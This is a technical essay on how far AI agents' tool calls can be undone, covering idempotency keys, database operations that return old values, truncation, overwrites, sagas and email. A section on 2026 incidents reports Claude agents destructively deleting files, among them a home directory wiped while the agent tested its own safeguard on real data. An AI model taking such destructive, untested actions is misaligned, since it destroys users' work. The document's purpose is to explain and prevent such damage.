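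By default, storing an item under an existing key replaces the old item. The `attribute_not_exists` condition makes the request fail instead if the key is taken. If the first attempt succeeded but timed out, a retry with this condition fails rather than writing again. The caller can ask for the failure response to include the existing item, then compare it with the item it tried to store.

The comparison matters most for readable keys such as `login-bug`, which another agent might have chosen independently. If both agents stored identical contents, the comparison doesn't show which agent created the item. Random keys make it extremely unlikely that two agents will use the same key.

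An agent that knows the identifier still can't tell whether the request has finished. Suppose the agent gives up after a timeout and deletes the item while the original request is still on its way. The delete finds nothing, and then the original request arrives and creates the item. The agent therefore needs to check again later or keep the key reserved. Most issue trackers number issues themselves, so the agent can't choose the identifier.

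### Idempotency keys

A client can use an idempotency key when the server chooses the identifier. The payment company Stripe accepts one on every POST request in version 1 of its API. As Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains, the client generates the key, preferably a random string, and sends it with the request. Stripe saves the first reply and returns it whenever the client repeats the request with the same key. If the repeated request has different parameters, it fails.

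Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes a case in which an operation succeeds but the client doesn't receive the result. When the client repeats the request, the server sends the stored result instead of performing the operation again. If the operation created a customer record, the result includes the customer's identifier, which the client can then use to delete the record.

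If the original request never reached Stripe, repeating it to find out which customer record to delete creates that record for the first time. This does little harm with a customer record, but repeating a charge request might take a customer's money just to get the payment identifier that a refund requires.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, and a request that reuses a key after Stripe removes it can create a second object. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises clients to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one. To find out what happened, it advises them to look up the object, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and use Stripe's notifications. Version 2 of the API has a 30-day window.

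A saved reply may also lack the identifier. If the server fails partway through and returns error 500, the operation may still have had effects, but version 1 of Stripe's API returns the same error for every retry with the same idempotency key. Version 2 tries to finish the failed work on a retry and returns an updated reply. For version 1, Stripe recommends including an identifier from the client's own records in the new object's metadata, which holds extra fields set by the client. If the client logs that identifier, it can later recognize the object without having received Stripe's identifier.

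Some systems compute the idempotency key from the contents of the request, so the agent doesn't have to remember it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which a tool's developer lists the input fields that form the key, and a call that repeats those fields' values within 24 hours returns the first call's result. This stops a retried `ticket.create` from producing two tickets. However, if an agent deliberately files two tickets with the same values in those fields, the second call returns the first ticket. The log then contains two create calls, but only one ticket exists, and undoing the second call deletes the ticket that the first one made.

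To avoid this, the log has to record whether a reply was a repeat. Stripe marks repeated replies with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, so the log needs to keep that header as well as the body.

Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents and a time period. Two identical requests can then both go through if they fall in different periods. But a retry that crosses from one period into the next also gets a new key, so the server treats it as a new request.

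#### Whether agents use the keys

Li repeated part of the experiment with services that accepted a key on every write that wasn't already safe to repeat. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried a slow request with its original key, none of the 432 retries created a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries created one. Agents made up a new key for two other retries, once by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both created duplicates.

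Liu and colleagues found that a distracting label can also lead a model to choose the wrong key. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the valid original key and clear rules for using it, and some prompts also showed a second, invalid key. Luna reused the original in all 40 decisions when there was no second key, in 39 of 40 when the second was labeled "Alternative key string", and in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The study covers only four software tasks, and invalid keys with such misleading names may be rare in practice. Still, there is little reason to leave the choice to the model, since the software that runs the agent can generate one key for each intended action, save it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry.

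### Recreated objects get new identifiers

Deleting an object usually undoes its creation, but an agent can't reverse a deletion by creating the object again. If an agent deletes issue 4127 and then creates an issue with the same title and text, the tracker gives the new issue a different number. Links in emails and code comments still contain 4127. The agent can restore the original under its own number only if the service has an undelete function.

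Deleting an AWS *role*, an identity that programs take on to obtain permissions, can break access even if an agent recreates the role with the same name and settings. When an administrator saves a policy that gives a particular role access to a resource, AWS stores the role's internal identifier in place of its name. The recreated role has a different identifier, so the old policy doesn't grant it access until an administrator saves the policy again with the new role in it. AWS designed this to stop anyone who can create roles from taking over a deleted role's access by reusing its name.

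Slack identifies each message in a channel by a timestamp, which it returns when an agent posts the message. Replies in a thread store the timestamp of the message that started it. If an agent deletes that message and posts the same text again, the new message has a different timestamp, so the replies stay with the old thread and existing links don't lead to the new message.

New identifiers also make earlier calls harder to undo. Suppose an agent created issue 4127, assigned it to Ana and then deleted it, and somebody wants to undo the last two steps. Recreating the issue gives it a new number, 4130. The next step is to unassign Ana, but the log entry for the assignment refers to 4127. An undo tool has to record that 4130 has replaced 4127 and translate every earlier entry. It can't do this for references held by other people or services, some of which it may have no record of.

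### Calls that may change nothing

Adding the label "bug" to an issue raises the same problem as the planning action add-f: if the issue already had the label, the right undo is to do nothing. The reply can distinguish the two cases. Write r(s) for the reply to a call that starts from state s, and as before let x be the arguments and f(s) the state afterwards. An inverse that uses the reply is a rule g such that

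for every s in D, running g(x, r(s)) from f(s) ends in s.

When the inverse can use the reply, two starting states may lead to the same final state as long as their replies differ. If the replies are also the same, no such inverse exists, for the reason given earlier.

Herlihy and Koskinen (2008), in *Transactional Boosting*, use this approach to undo operations in programs where many tasks share the same data. A *transaction* is a group of operations that must take effect either completely or not at all. As a transaction runs, it logs an inverse for each call, and if it has to stop, it runs the inverses in reverse order. For a set, a collection in which each item appears at most once, the inverses are these:

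| Call | Reply | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| `add(x)` | true, because x was not there | `remove(x)` |
| `add(x)` | false, because x was already there | Nothing |
| `remove(x)` | true, because x was there | `add(x)` |
| `remove(x)` | false, because x was not there | Nothing |
| `contains(x)` | Either | Nothing |

An issue's labels form a set, so the table would apply directly if the tracker's reply contained the true-or-false value. GitHub's reply instead lists all the issue's labels after the call, and the list includes "bug" whether or not the call added it. The caller must read the labels beforehand to know whether undoing the call means removing "bug".

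Herlihy and Koskinen also use locks to stop other transactions from interfering. Without them, another transaction could, for instance, remove x between the `add` and its undo. Agents working on an ordinary shared service rarely have such locks.

PostgreSQL 19 added another such operation, "get or create", in which a single command returns an existing row or inserts a new one (PostgreSQL, 2026). If the caller asks only for the row's `id`, the reply doesn't show which happened. The caller can also ask for the row's old values, which are normally empty if the command inserted the row and present if the row already existed. `RETURNING id, old.id` therefore shows whether undoing the command requires a delete.

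#### Identifiers that nobody needs to return

Herlihy and Koskinen's example of a unique-identifier generator shows that an undo can sometimes leave a change in place. A transaction asks the generator for a number, receives 17 and then aborts. The exact inverse is to return 17 so that another transaction can use it. But callers only need their numbers to be unique, so the generator can postpone the return indefinitely. The resulting gap in the sequence is harmless unless the available numbers run out.

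The same reasoning applies to issue trackers. After someone deletes issue 4127, the next issue can be numbered 4128, but hardly anyone would require an undo to restore the tracker's internal counter. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar leftover in the SQLite database, where dropping a newly created table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind.

#### Machine-checked inverses

Such inverses are easy to get wrong when worked out by hand, especially in cases where the operation changed nothing. In *Verification of semantic commutativity conditions and inverse operations on linked data structures*, Kim and Rinard (2011) wrote an inverse for every state-changing operation on several implementations of sets, maps and lists, and verified each one by machine. They wanted the inverses for speculative parallel computing, in which a program runs operations early and undoes them if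 they turn out to conflict. Applying an inverse there is often more efficient than saving and restoring the whole data structure.

A map stores values under keys, and `put(k, v)` stores v under k, replacing any value already there. The operation returns the previous value, or null if there was none. If r is that reply, the inverse is:

- if r is null, `remove(k)`
- otherwise, `put(k, r)`

For example, `put("status", "final")` leaves the same map whether the status was previously "draft" or missing. If it was "draft", the call returns "draft" and the inverse puts that value back. If it was missing, the call returns null and the inverse removes the entry. This rule works only if null is never a stored value. Java's `HashMap` allows null values, so a null reply could mean either that the key was missing or that its value was null.

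Replacing an element in a list also returns the old element, which the inverse writes back. Removing an element by position returns the element, and the arguments already contain the position, so the inverse can reinsert the element there. The proofs show that an undo restores a data structure's contents, such as a map's keys and values, but not necessarily its layout in memory.

### Writes that return what they replaced

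Some databases can return the old value from an ordinary write, much like `put`. In DynamoDB, the caller sets the `ReturnValues` option to `ALL_OLD`. If the write replaced an item, the reply contains the old item, and the caller can undo the write by storing the old item again. If the reply contains no item, the key was unused, and the caller can undo the write by deleting the new item. Deletes accept the same option, and the reply contains the deleted item. The caller supplies the primary key when it puts the item back, so the restored item keeps its original identifier.

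The default setting, `NONE`, returns nothing, so the same overwrite can't be undone from the log. AWS charges nothing extra for `ALL_OLD` and counts no additional reads, so the only drawback is a somewhat larger reply. A developer who builds a DynamoDB tool for an agent could use `ALL_OLD` for every write. This is also safer than reading the item first, because somebody else could change the item between the read and the write.

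In PostgreSQL, `DELETE ... RETURNING *` returns every deleted row in full. For updates, `RETURNING` gave only the new contents until version 18 added access to old values. An example in the documentation adds 10% to the price of every product costing 99.99 or less. Dividing by 1.10 cannot reliably undo this change, because a product that now costs 104.50 may have cost 95 before, or it may have cost 104.50 all along. Adding `RETURNING product_no, old.price` to the command lists the products that changed and their previous prices.

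The same feature makes an upsert reversible from its reply, whereas Route 53's UPSERT cannot be reversed from its arguments alone. For an `INSERT` that updates the existing row if there is a conflict, the reply includes old values only if the row already existed. The undo restores those values if they are present and deletes the new row if they are not.

`RETURNING` covers only the rows that the command itself targets. A database can also be set up to delete related rows automatically, such as a customer's orders when someone deletes the customer. The reply then contains the customer but not the orders, and reinserting the customer doesn't restore them. Triggers, which are code that the database runs when a row changes, can also alter other tables, and the reply doesn't include those changes either.

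A retry can also make the reply useless for undo, even though repeating an overwrite doesn't harm the data. Suppose an item's status is "draft" and the agent overwrites it with "final", using `ALL_OLD`. The write succeeds, but the reply containing "draft" is lost. When the agent retries, the reply contains "final", because the first attempt already replaced "draft". An undo based on that reply would leave the status as "final". Similarly, if the reply to a successful `add(x)` is lost, the retry returns false, and the agent could wrongly conclude that there is nothing to undo.

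Client libraries often retry automatically, so the log may show a single successful call with the second attempt's reply. A caller that needs a reliable undo can turn off automatic retries for these writes, or read the old item first and write only if it hasn't changed. A server could also save the first reply under an idempotency key, so that a retry returns "draft" again.

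## Hard deletes, truncation and blind overwrites

A typical overwrite or delete returns only a confirmation, so the old content is in neither the arguments nor the reply. It can't be worked out from the system's final state either, because many different starting states lead to the same one. Few tools have an option like DynamoDB's `ALL_OLD`, which returns the item that a write replaced.

Suppose an agent has a `write_file` tool that replaces a file's entire contents, and it makes the same call on two people's computers.

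| | Ana's computer | Ben's computer |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` before the call | `Door code 4417` | `Buy milk` |
| Arguments in the log | `notes.txt`, `Done` | `notes.txt`, `Done` |
| Reply in the log | `OK, wrote 4 bytes` | `OK, wrote 4 bytes` |
| `notes.txt` after the call | `Done` | `Done` |
| Text needed to undo the call | `Door code 4417` | `Buy milk` |

Ana and Ben need different undo calls, but their log entries and files are identical. On a third computer, where `notes.txt` hadn't existed beforehand, the log entry would be the same, but the right undo would be to delete the file.

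If the reply also gave the length of Ana's old file, 14 bytes, that would rule out Ben's file but still leave 256¹⁴ possible files, about 5 × 10³³, because each byte can have 256 values. To tell N starting states apart, a record must have at least N possible values. An arbitrary file of n bytes has 256ⁿ possible contents, so the record also needs n bytes. Compression can shorten the record for ordinary text, which makes up a tiny share of all possible files, but a size, a date or a checksum is far too short to replace the content.

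### Deletes by identifier

A delete call usually gives only the identifier of the object to remove. If an agent calls `delete_page 81` on a company wiki, where page 81 is next year's budget, the log entry lacks at least four things needed to restore the page.

| Missing from the log | On page 81 | Result if the undo leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The text and tables | A blank page |
| Metadata | Ana created the page in March | The agent appears as the creator, with today's date |
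| Permissions | Only four managers can read it | The whole company may be able to read the new page |
| Children | Six subpages and 30 comments | The subpages and comments stay lost |

Deleting a page undoes its creation because a creation always starts from the same state, in which the page doesn't exist. A deletion always ends in that state, whatever text, readers and subpages the page had. To undo the deletion, `create_page` would need all of that information, but the log of the delete has only the number 81.

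Even a caller who saved everything may not be able to restore it all, because many services set the creator and creation date themselves and don't accept them as arguments. The new page also gets a new identifier, as the recreated issue did in the tracker.

Oracle's *TRUNCATE TABLE* says that a user who drops and recreates a table must also regrant privileges on it, recreate its indexes, integrity constraints and triggers, and respecify its storage parameters. None of these appear in `DROP TABLE employees`. If the user restores every row but forgets the privileges, the applications that used the table still can't read it.

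To be able to undo a delete, an agent must therefore first export the full object, including its permissions and children. This may be much more than the agent sees when it opens the page. A DNS record in Amazon's Route 53 can be restored from the values in the delete request because the record consists of little else.

### Cascades and wildcards

Some deletes don't identify everything they remove. In a database, a *foreign key* is a column that refers to a row in another table, such as the customer number on an order. If the key has the option `ON DELETE CASCADE`, deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders, and possibly the rows that refer to those orders. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 42` could remove one customer, three orders and eleven order lines. PostgreSQL would return `DELETE 1`, because the count covers only the table in the command.

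To prepare an undo, the caller has to follow the foreign keys from the customer table and copy the matching rows from each related table. Copying them in the same transaction as the delete, with suitable locks, prevents someone else from adding an order after the copy.

Emptying a table can cascade too. With the `CASCADE` option, Oracle's `TRUNCATE TABLE` also empties the tables that refer to the named one through such keys, then the tables that refer to those, and so on. PostgreSQL has a similar option, but by default it refuses to truncate a table if a table outside the command refers to it, according to a copy of its manual on begriffs open source. When a command does run under that default, the deleted rows are still lost, but the log lists every table it emptied.

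Commands with wildcards also omit the list of files they delete. When an agent runs `rm *.log`, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) replaces `*.log` with the names of all matching files before `rm` starts, so a log of what the agent typed contains only the pattern. Searching for the pattern afterwards finds nothing, or finds log files that appeared later. A command with a variable can omit even more, since the text `rm -rf "$target"` doesn't identify the directory it deletes.

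With `-v`, `rm` prints the name of each file it removes. The names help locate the right files in a backup, but they can't replace one. If there is no backup, the deletion can be undone only if every matching file was copied first.

### Three cases of lost files in 2026

A directory tree can also contain links to other places, so a recursive delete may remove files outside the directory in its arguments. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes the mechanism in the most detail and adds that nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss.

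The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to, but left the junctions themselves in place.

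The script logged 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the other 48,218, or 87%, to the live project. A command to delete the mirror contains the mirror's path, but not the locations its junctions lead to. Listing the junctions and their targets beforehand would have revealed the danger, but undoing the deletion would still have required a copy of the files.

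The project did have a version history in Git, but Git normally keeps that history in a folder called `.git` inside the project, and the script deleted files there too. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the history was unrecoverable. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so there was little chance of stopping it halfway.

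A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot reported losing his home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. In his post, which Campbell (2026) transcribed on Mastodon, he wrote that Claude had run `rm -rf` on the directory to test a sandbox it was building. The option `-r` deletes all subfolders too, and `-f` skips confirmation prompts.

*AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) retells Guillemot's account of asking Claude Fable for a script to clean up the temporary files his agents had left behind. Fable started its own safety review, during which the system switched to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model found that a link in the temporary folder could lead the script to delete files elsewhere, which is also how the September deletion went wrong. The solution was a "safe" delete tool that was supposed to refuse any target outside the temporary folder. To test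 this, the model ran the tool on the real home directory, and the tool deleted it.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 GB and a week's work. It attributes the failure to a "variable collision", which presumably means two parts of the script used the same variable name. Guillemot wrote that everything was gone. A throwaway folder outside the temporary directory would have tested the tool just as well, without risking any important files if the test failed.

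In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, after he asked it to renumber some pages. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Dropbox had kept its own version history where the agent couldn't reach it. Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the exact operation, the model and the interface Baude used are not public.

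### Truncation

Truncating something means cutting it short, often to nothing. Programmers use the word for shortening a file, for emptying an existing file when the shell redirects output onto it, and for emptying a database table.

On Linux, `truncate -s 100 report.txt` keeps the first 100 bytes of the file and discards the rest. Any two longer files with the same first 100 bytes therefore end up identical. To be able to undo the call, the caller needs to read only the bytes after the hundredth beforehand. If the file is shorter than 100 bytes, the command extends it to 100 with zero bytes. This discards no data, but the caller still needs the old length to undo it.

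The same program also accepts relative sizes. `truncate -s +10` adds ten zero bytes to the end of a file and `truncate -s -10` removes them, so lengthening a file this way can be undone from the arguments alone. If the file is shortened first, lengthening it again restores its size but leaves zeros in place of the last ten bytes, so the arguments aren't enough to undo shortening.

#### Shell redirection

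In a shell command, `>` sends a program's output to a file. If the file already exists, the shell empties it before the program starts. `echo Done > notes.txt` therefore has the same effect as the `write_file` call, except that it adds a line break at the end.

When a command's output is redirected with `>`, the shell empties the target file before the command runs, so a command can fail and still destroy the file's contents. If an agent runs `python report.py > report.txt` and the script crashes on its first line, last week's report is gone, though the error in the log may suggest that nothing changed. Similarly, trying to sort a file in place with `sort names.txt > names.txt` leaves it empty and produces no error, because the shell has already emptied the file by the time `sort` reads it.

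To be able to undo an overwrite, an agent must at least copy the target file first, if it exists. The agent can also avoid the overwrite by writing to a new filename. In the Bash shell, the `noclobber` setting makes `>` fail if the file already exists.

#### SQL TRUNCATE

`TRUNCATE TABLE orders` removes every row from the `orders` table. The log contains the table's name but not the deleted rows, and the reply may not include a row count. MySQL's *TRUNCATE TABLE Statement* explains that the usual reply is "0 rows affected", which users should interpret as "no information". Undoing the command requires a copy of the whole table made beforehand.

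A database that archives deleted rows may not archive truncated ones. Some teams archive rows with an `ON DELETE` trigger, which copies each row to another table when someone deletes it. MySQL truncates a table by dropping and recreating it, so these triggers don't run. PostgreSQL doesn't run them on truncation either, but a team could use an `ON TRUNCATE` trigger to copy the table first.

Truncating a table in MySQL also resets the counter that numbers new rows. Suppose the rows in an orders table were numbered up to 500, and someone deleted rows 480 to 500 last year. If an agent truncates the table and then reinserts the saved rows with their old numbers, the highest number is 479, so the next new row gets 480 instead of 501. An old email that mentions order 480 would then appear to refer to the new order.

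### Rolling back a TRUNCATE

A database transaction lets a user undo changes without a saved copy. The user opens the transaction, runs some commands, and either makes the changes permanent with `COMMIT` or abandons them with `ROLLBACK`. Databases differ in whether `ROLLBACK` restores the rows of a truncated table.

| Database | Does `ROLLBACK` restore a truncated table? |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Yes, before `COMMIT` |
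| MySQL | No, because `TRUNCATE` commits immediately |
| Oracle | No |
| YugabyteDB | Not reliably, because `TRUNCATE` is not transactional |

According to PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE(7)*, the database undoes the truncation if the surrounding transaction doesn't commit. An early version of PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* describes a command that couldn't run inside a transaction block because there was no way to roll it back. That restriction was inconvenient but safe, since anyone counting on a rollback got an error before any rows were deleted.

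MySQL instead accepts `TRUNCATE` inside a transaction and commits. In MySQL's *Bug #14965 transaction* (2005), a user started a transaction, truncated a table and sent `ROLLBACK`. MySQL returned `Query OK`, but the table was still empty. The response to the bug report was that this is expected behavior. An agent that relied on `Query OK` would conclude that the rows were back.

The commit also covers everything earlier in the transaction. If an agent deletes some customer records, truncates a table and then rolls back, the records stay deleted, even though a rollback just before the truncation would have restored them (assuming InnoDB, MySQL's default storage engine). Many other MySQL commands commit implicitly, including `DROP TABLE` and `RENAME TABLE`. A table rename is easy to reverse from its arguments, but it makes any earlier deletes in the same transaction permanent.

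Oracle can't roll back a truncation either. Its `FLASHBACK TABLE` command can return a table to an earlier state even after a commit, but it doesn't work on a truncated table. A rollback can undo an ordinary `DELETE` before a commit, because Oracle saves the old rows in a dedicated undo area, as Morgan's Library's *Oracle Truncate* describes. Deleting every row takes longer than truncating the table, partly because of this extra work.

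Even a database designed to be compatible with PostgreSQL can handle `TRUNCATE` differently. For YugabyteDB, a distributed database of this kind, Yugabyte's *truncate* advises against using the command in a transaction with several steps and suggests `DELETE FROM table` for smaller datasets. A tool that labels `TRUNCATE` as reversible or irreversible therefore needs to identify the database as well as the command.

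#### Why the commit matters

PostgreSQL can roll back a truncation because it normally gives the table a new, empty file and keeps the old one until the transaction ends. `ROLLBACK` restores the old file and `COMMIT` deletes it, so a `ROLLBACK` after the commit can't recover the data. A database administrator may still be able to restore a backup, but that could also discard changes other people have made since it was taken.

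Most database clients commit each command automatically unless the user opens a transaction first. An agent that sends `TRUNCATE TABLE orders` outside a transaction therefore can't roll it back. Sending `BEGIN` in an earlier call doesn't help if the agent's tool opens a new connection for every call, because a transaction belongs to a single connection.

An agent also can't leave the transaction open until someone has time to review it, because `TRUNCATE` locks the table in PostgreSQL and nobody else can read or write it until the transaction ends. Holding the lock for a few seconds may be acceptable, and that gives the agent enough time to check that it emptied the right table. Waiting overnight for a person's approval would block every application that uses the table.

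After an ordinary `DELETE` commits in PostgreSQL, another transaction can sometimes recover the rows. A transaction can work from a *snapshot*, a view of the database at one moment, and if that snapshot predates the delete, the transaction can still read the old rows and copy them out. This doesn't work for `TRUNCATE`, because the table appears empty even to transactions with older snapshots.

### Blind overwrites

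The log lacks the old value after a blind overwrite, just as it does after a delete, though the overwrite may look less dangerous because it leaves something useful in place. How much the caller has to read beforehand depends on the operation.

| Operation | Missing from the log | Smallest prior read |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file write | Whether the file existed, and its old content | The file |
| SQL `UPDATE` that sets a constant | Which rows changed, and their old values | The key and old value of each matching row |
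| HTTP PUT | Whether anything was at the address, and its old content | A GET of the same address |
| Upsert | Whether the row existed, and its old values | The row with that key |
| Move onto an existing name | Whether the target existed, and its old content | The target file |
| Forced Git push | Which commit the branch pointed to | That commit's identifier, if the commit itself survives |

If the undo must also restore a file's permissions and modification time, the caller must save those along with its content. If no file existed before the operation, the caller should record that explicitly, since a missing backup could also mean that the backup failed.

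#### SQL updates

The condition in an SQL `UPDATE` can reduce what the caller needs to read. Setting the price of every tea to 10 requires a list of all the teas with their old prices. But consider this command:

`UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE status = 'open'`

The log shows that every ticket the command changed was previously open, but it doesn't show which tickets those were. Their current state doesn't identify them either, because they now look the same as the tickets that were already closed. Undoing the command therefore requires at least a list of the open tickets' numbers, read before the command runs.

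If the condition were `WHERE id = 7 AND status = 'open'`, the update would check the value it replaces, so it would no longer be blind and the caller would not need to read the row first. Ignoring triggers, one changed row in the reply would mean that ticket 7 was open, and the caller could undo the update by setting the status back to "open". If no rows changed, there would be nothing to undo.

When a prior read is necessary, it should be in the same transaction as the update. In many databases, `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` reads the rows and locks them, so the saved values can't become outdated before the update runs.

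#### PUT and upserts

A caller would naturally send a GET to the same address before an HTTP PUT, to save whatever the PUT may overwrite. If the server returns a document, the caller can undo the PUT by sending that document back. If it returns a 404 error, there was probably nothing there, and the caller can undo the PUT with a DELETE.

But a GET reply can be incomplete, because services often leave out passwords and other secrets or replace them with asterisks. Sending the asterisks back would not restore the password. PUT also replaces the whole document, which makes it easy to lose data by accident. If a customer record has ten fields and an agent sends a PUT with only the three it wants to set, a service that strictly follows the standard removes the other seven, and their values are not in the log.

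An upsert usually needs a smaller read because it changes only the columns it names. If it sets only a customer's email address, the caller first has to look up whether the customer exists and, if so, the current address. Some databases can return old values, so the caller can get the same information from the reply.

#### Moving onto an existing name

On Linux, `mv draft.txt final.txt` replaces any existing `final.txt`. The draft's content survives under the new name, so only the old `final.txt` needs a backup.

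The agent can protect that file without copying it by first moving it to an unused name such as `final-old.txt`. This takes almost no time on the same disk, however large the file is. Both moves then go to unused names, so each can be undone from its arguments alone. Undoing them in reverse order restores both files.

If `final.txt` is a directory, the same command puts the draft inside it instead. The caller therefore has to check whether the target exists and what kind of object it is.

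#### Forced Git pushes

Git stores successive versions of a project as *commits*, and a *branch* is a named pointer to the latest commit in a line of work. Pushing uploads new commits to a shared repository. Git normally rejects a push that would drop commits from the shared branch. `git push --force` overrides this and points the branch at whatever commit the sender chose.

Even if a forced push discards a month of work, someone can undo it by pointing the branch back to the old commit, using that commit's identifier. The identifier is computed from the commit's contents and history and is typically 40 characters long. Running `git ls-remote` before the push shows the identifier of the commit a shared branch points to. Git also prints a shortened form of the old identifier when it reports a forced update, so a log that includes Git's output may be enough.

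This works only while a copy of the commits exists. Once no branch or other reference leads to them, Git may eventually delete them from the server. If a colleague pushed them and the agent never downloaded them, the agent's repository doesn't have them either. Running `git fetch` before the forced push gives the agent a copy that remains even if the server deletes its own, but it misses any commits pushed between the two commands.

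### Conditional writes

A conditional write protects other people's work from accidental overwrites. Suppose an agent fetches a web page with the entity tag `v7`, and then Ana saves a correction.

| Step | Ordinary PUT | PUT with `If-Match: "v7"` |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches the page | Version 7 | Version 7 |
| Ana saves a correction | Version 8 | Version 8 |
| Agent sends its PUT | Replaces version 8 | Fails, and version 8 stays |

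If Ana makes no correction, the conditional PUT succeeds and the agent's text replaces version 7. The log contains the label `v7` but not the old text, because checking a condition doesn't make a copy. The condition also doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. If the agent fetched the latest version and then replaced it with nonsense, the tag would still match.

If the agent saved version 7 first, the condition also ensures that the saved copy is the text the agent replaced. After the ordinary PUT in the table, restoring that copy would bring back version 7 without Ana's correction.

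Undoing a write doesn't require a saved copy if the write only happens when the target is absent, as with HTTP's `If-None-Match: *`, DynamoDB's `attribute_not_exists` and Bash's `noclobber`. But the caller has to know whether the write succeeded, and some tools don't make this clear. For example, `mv -n` skips a move if the target exists, and some versions report success even then.

Git's `--force-with-lease` option makes a forced push conditional. The caller can include the identifier of the commit the branch should point to, and the push fails if the branch has moved. The log of a successful push then contains the old identifier, so anyone who still has that commit can restore the branch from the log. The label `v7` could be used to restore the old page only if the web server kept that page and let callers retrieve it by label.

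## Messages, payments and other effects outside the system

Suppose an agent emails Ana that a product launch is on Friday when it is really on Monday. The log contains her address and the full text, and we also know that Ana hadn't received the message before. Unlike overwriting a file, sending the email loses no information. It still can't be undone, because no call can return Ana to not having read the email, and saving a copy of something beforehand doesn't change that.

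A caller also can't reverse a completed payment on its own. After an agent pays a supplier $500, the supplier's bank has a new entry in its books. Even if the payer knew the supplier's previous balance, it couldn't restore it, because only the bank can change those books. The caller can stop such a call before it takes effect outside the system, or ask someone else to help afterwards.

### Real actions and sagas

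*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions in a database transaction by what the system must do if the transaction aborts.

| Kind of action | Example | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Writing to a temporary file | The system can ignore it |
| Protected | Updating a database record | The system undoes it from the log |
| Real | Dispensing cash | The system can't undo it, so it must not have happened yet |

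The system therefore defers a real action until the transaction commits. When a customer withdraws $100 from a cash machine, for example, the bank's computer can debit the account, log an instruction to dispense $100, commit, and only then release the cash. If the debit fails, no cash has left the machine. Each deferred action has a number, so that a restart after a crash doesn't repeat it. If the action is on an outside service, that service has to check the number, much as it would an idempotency key.

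Deferral helps only with mistakes noticed before the commit. After that, only further transactions can alter the effects. Gray called these *compensating transactions*. For example, if a company underpays an employee, it makes a second payment for the difference. Accountants had long worked this way, annotating an error and adding a new entry but never altering the books. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray still held that a new transaction can reverse an earlier one's effects only as far as possible.

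One of Gray's examples from 1981 is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer. Each booking is a complete transaction with a different company, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agent has to cancel each booking separately. Gray proposed that every completed step return the name and parameters of its compensating transaction, which the system would log. The "undo context" in *NaSh* is much the same idea. If no automatic compensation exists, the logged step can be a message asking a person for help.

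*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) uses compensation to break up long transactions, which hold database resources and delay other transactions. A *saga* is a sequence of shorter transactions, and other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. Each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. The blog dimosr explains that when Tᵢ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cᵢ₋₁ back to C₁.

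Suppose an agent enrolls a customer in a course:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T₁: create a customer record | C₁: delete the record |
| T₂: charge the customer's card | C₂: refund the charge |
| T₃: reserve a seat | C₃: release the seat |

If the course is full, the reservation (T₃) fails. The agent then refunds the charge before deleting the record, because the refund may need details stored there. The reservation itself needs no compensation, since a failed transaction changes nothing. If the reservation times out instead, the agent has to find out whether it went through before compensating.

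If the agent sends a welcome email before reserving a seat and the course turns out to be full, the customer has been welcomed to a course they can't attend. Sending the email last avoids this, because no steps remain that could fail. Compensation can't hide intermediate steps from other people. If the agent reserves the last seat and releases it when a later step fails, another customer may already have seen a full course and booked elsewhere.

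### Email

When an agent calls `send_email`, a successful reply usually means only that the agent's mail provider has put the message in a queue. Mail servers then pass the message on using a standard called SMTP:

1. The provider's server connects to the mail server for Ana's address.
2. It gives the sender and the recipients, and Ana's server accepts or rejects each recipient.
3. It transmits the message and marks the end with a line that contains only a dot.
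4. Ana's server confirms that it has accepted the message. From then on, it is responsible for delivering the message or reporting a failure.
5. Ana's server puts the message in her mailbox.

The provider's server can abandon the message at any time before it transmits the final dot, because Ana's server has to discard an incomplete message. SMTP has no command for taking back a complete one. In practice, the agent can cancel the message only while it is still waiting in the provider's queue, and only if the provider offers a way to do so. An ordinary message may leave the queue within seconds. If it has recipients at several organizations, the provider delivers to each organization's server separately, so a late cancellation may stop only some of the copies.

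Mail programs offer several remedies for a mistaken email, and they do very different things.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Canceling a delayed send | The provider's queue | Nothing outside the provider |
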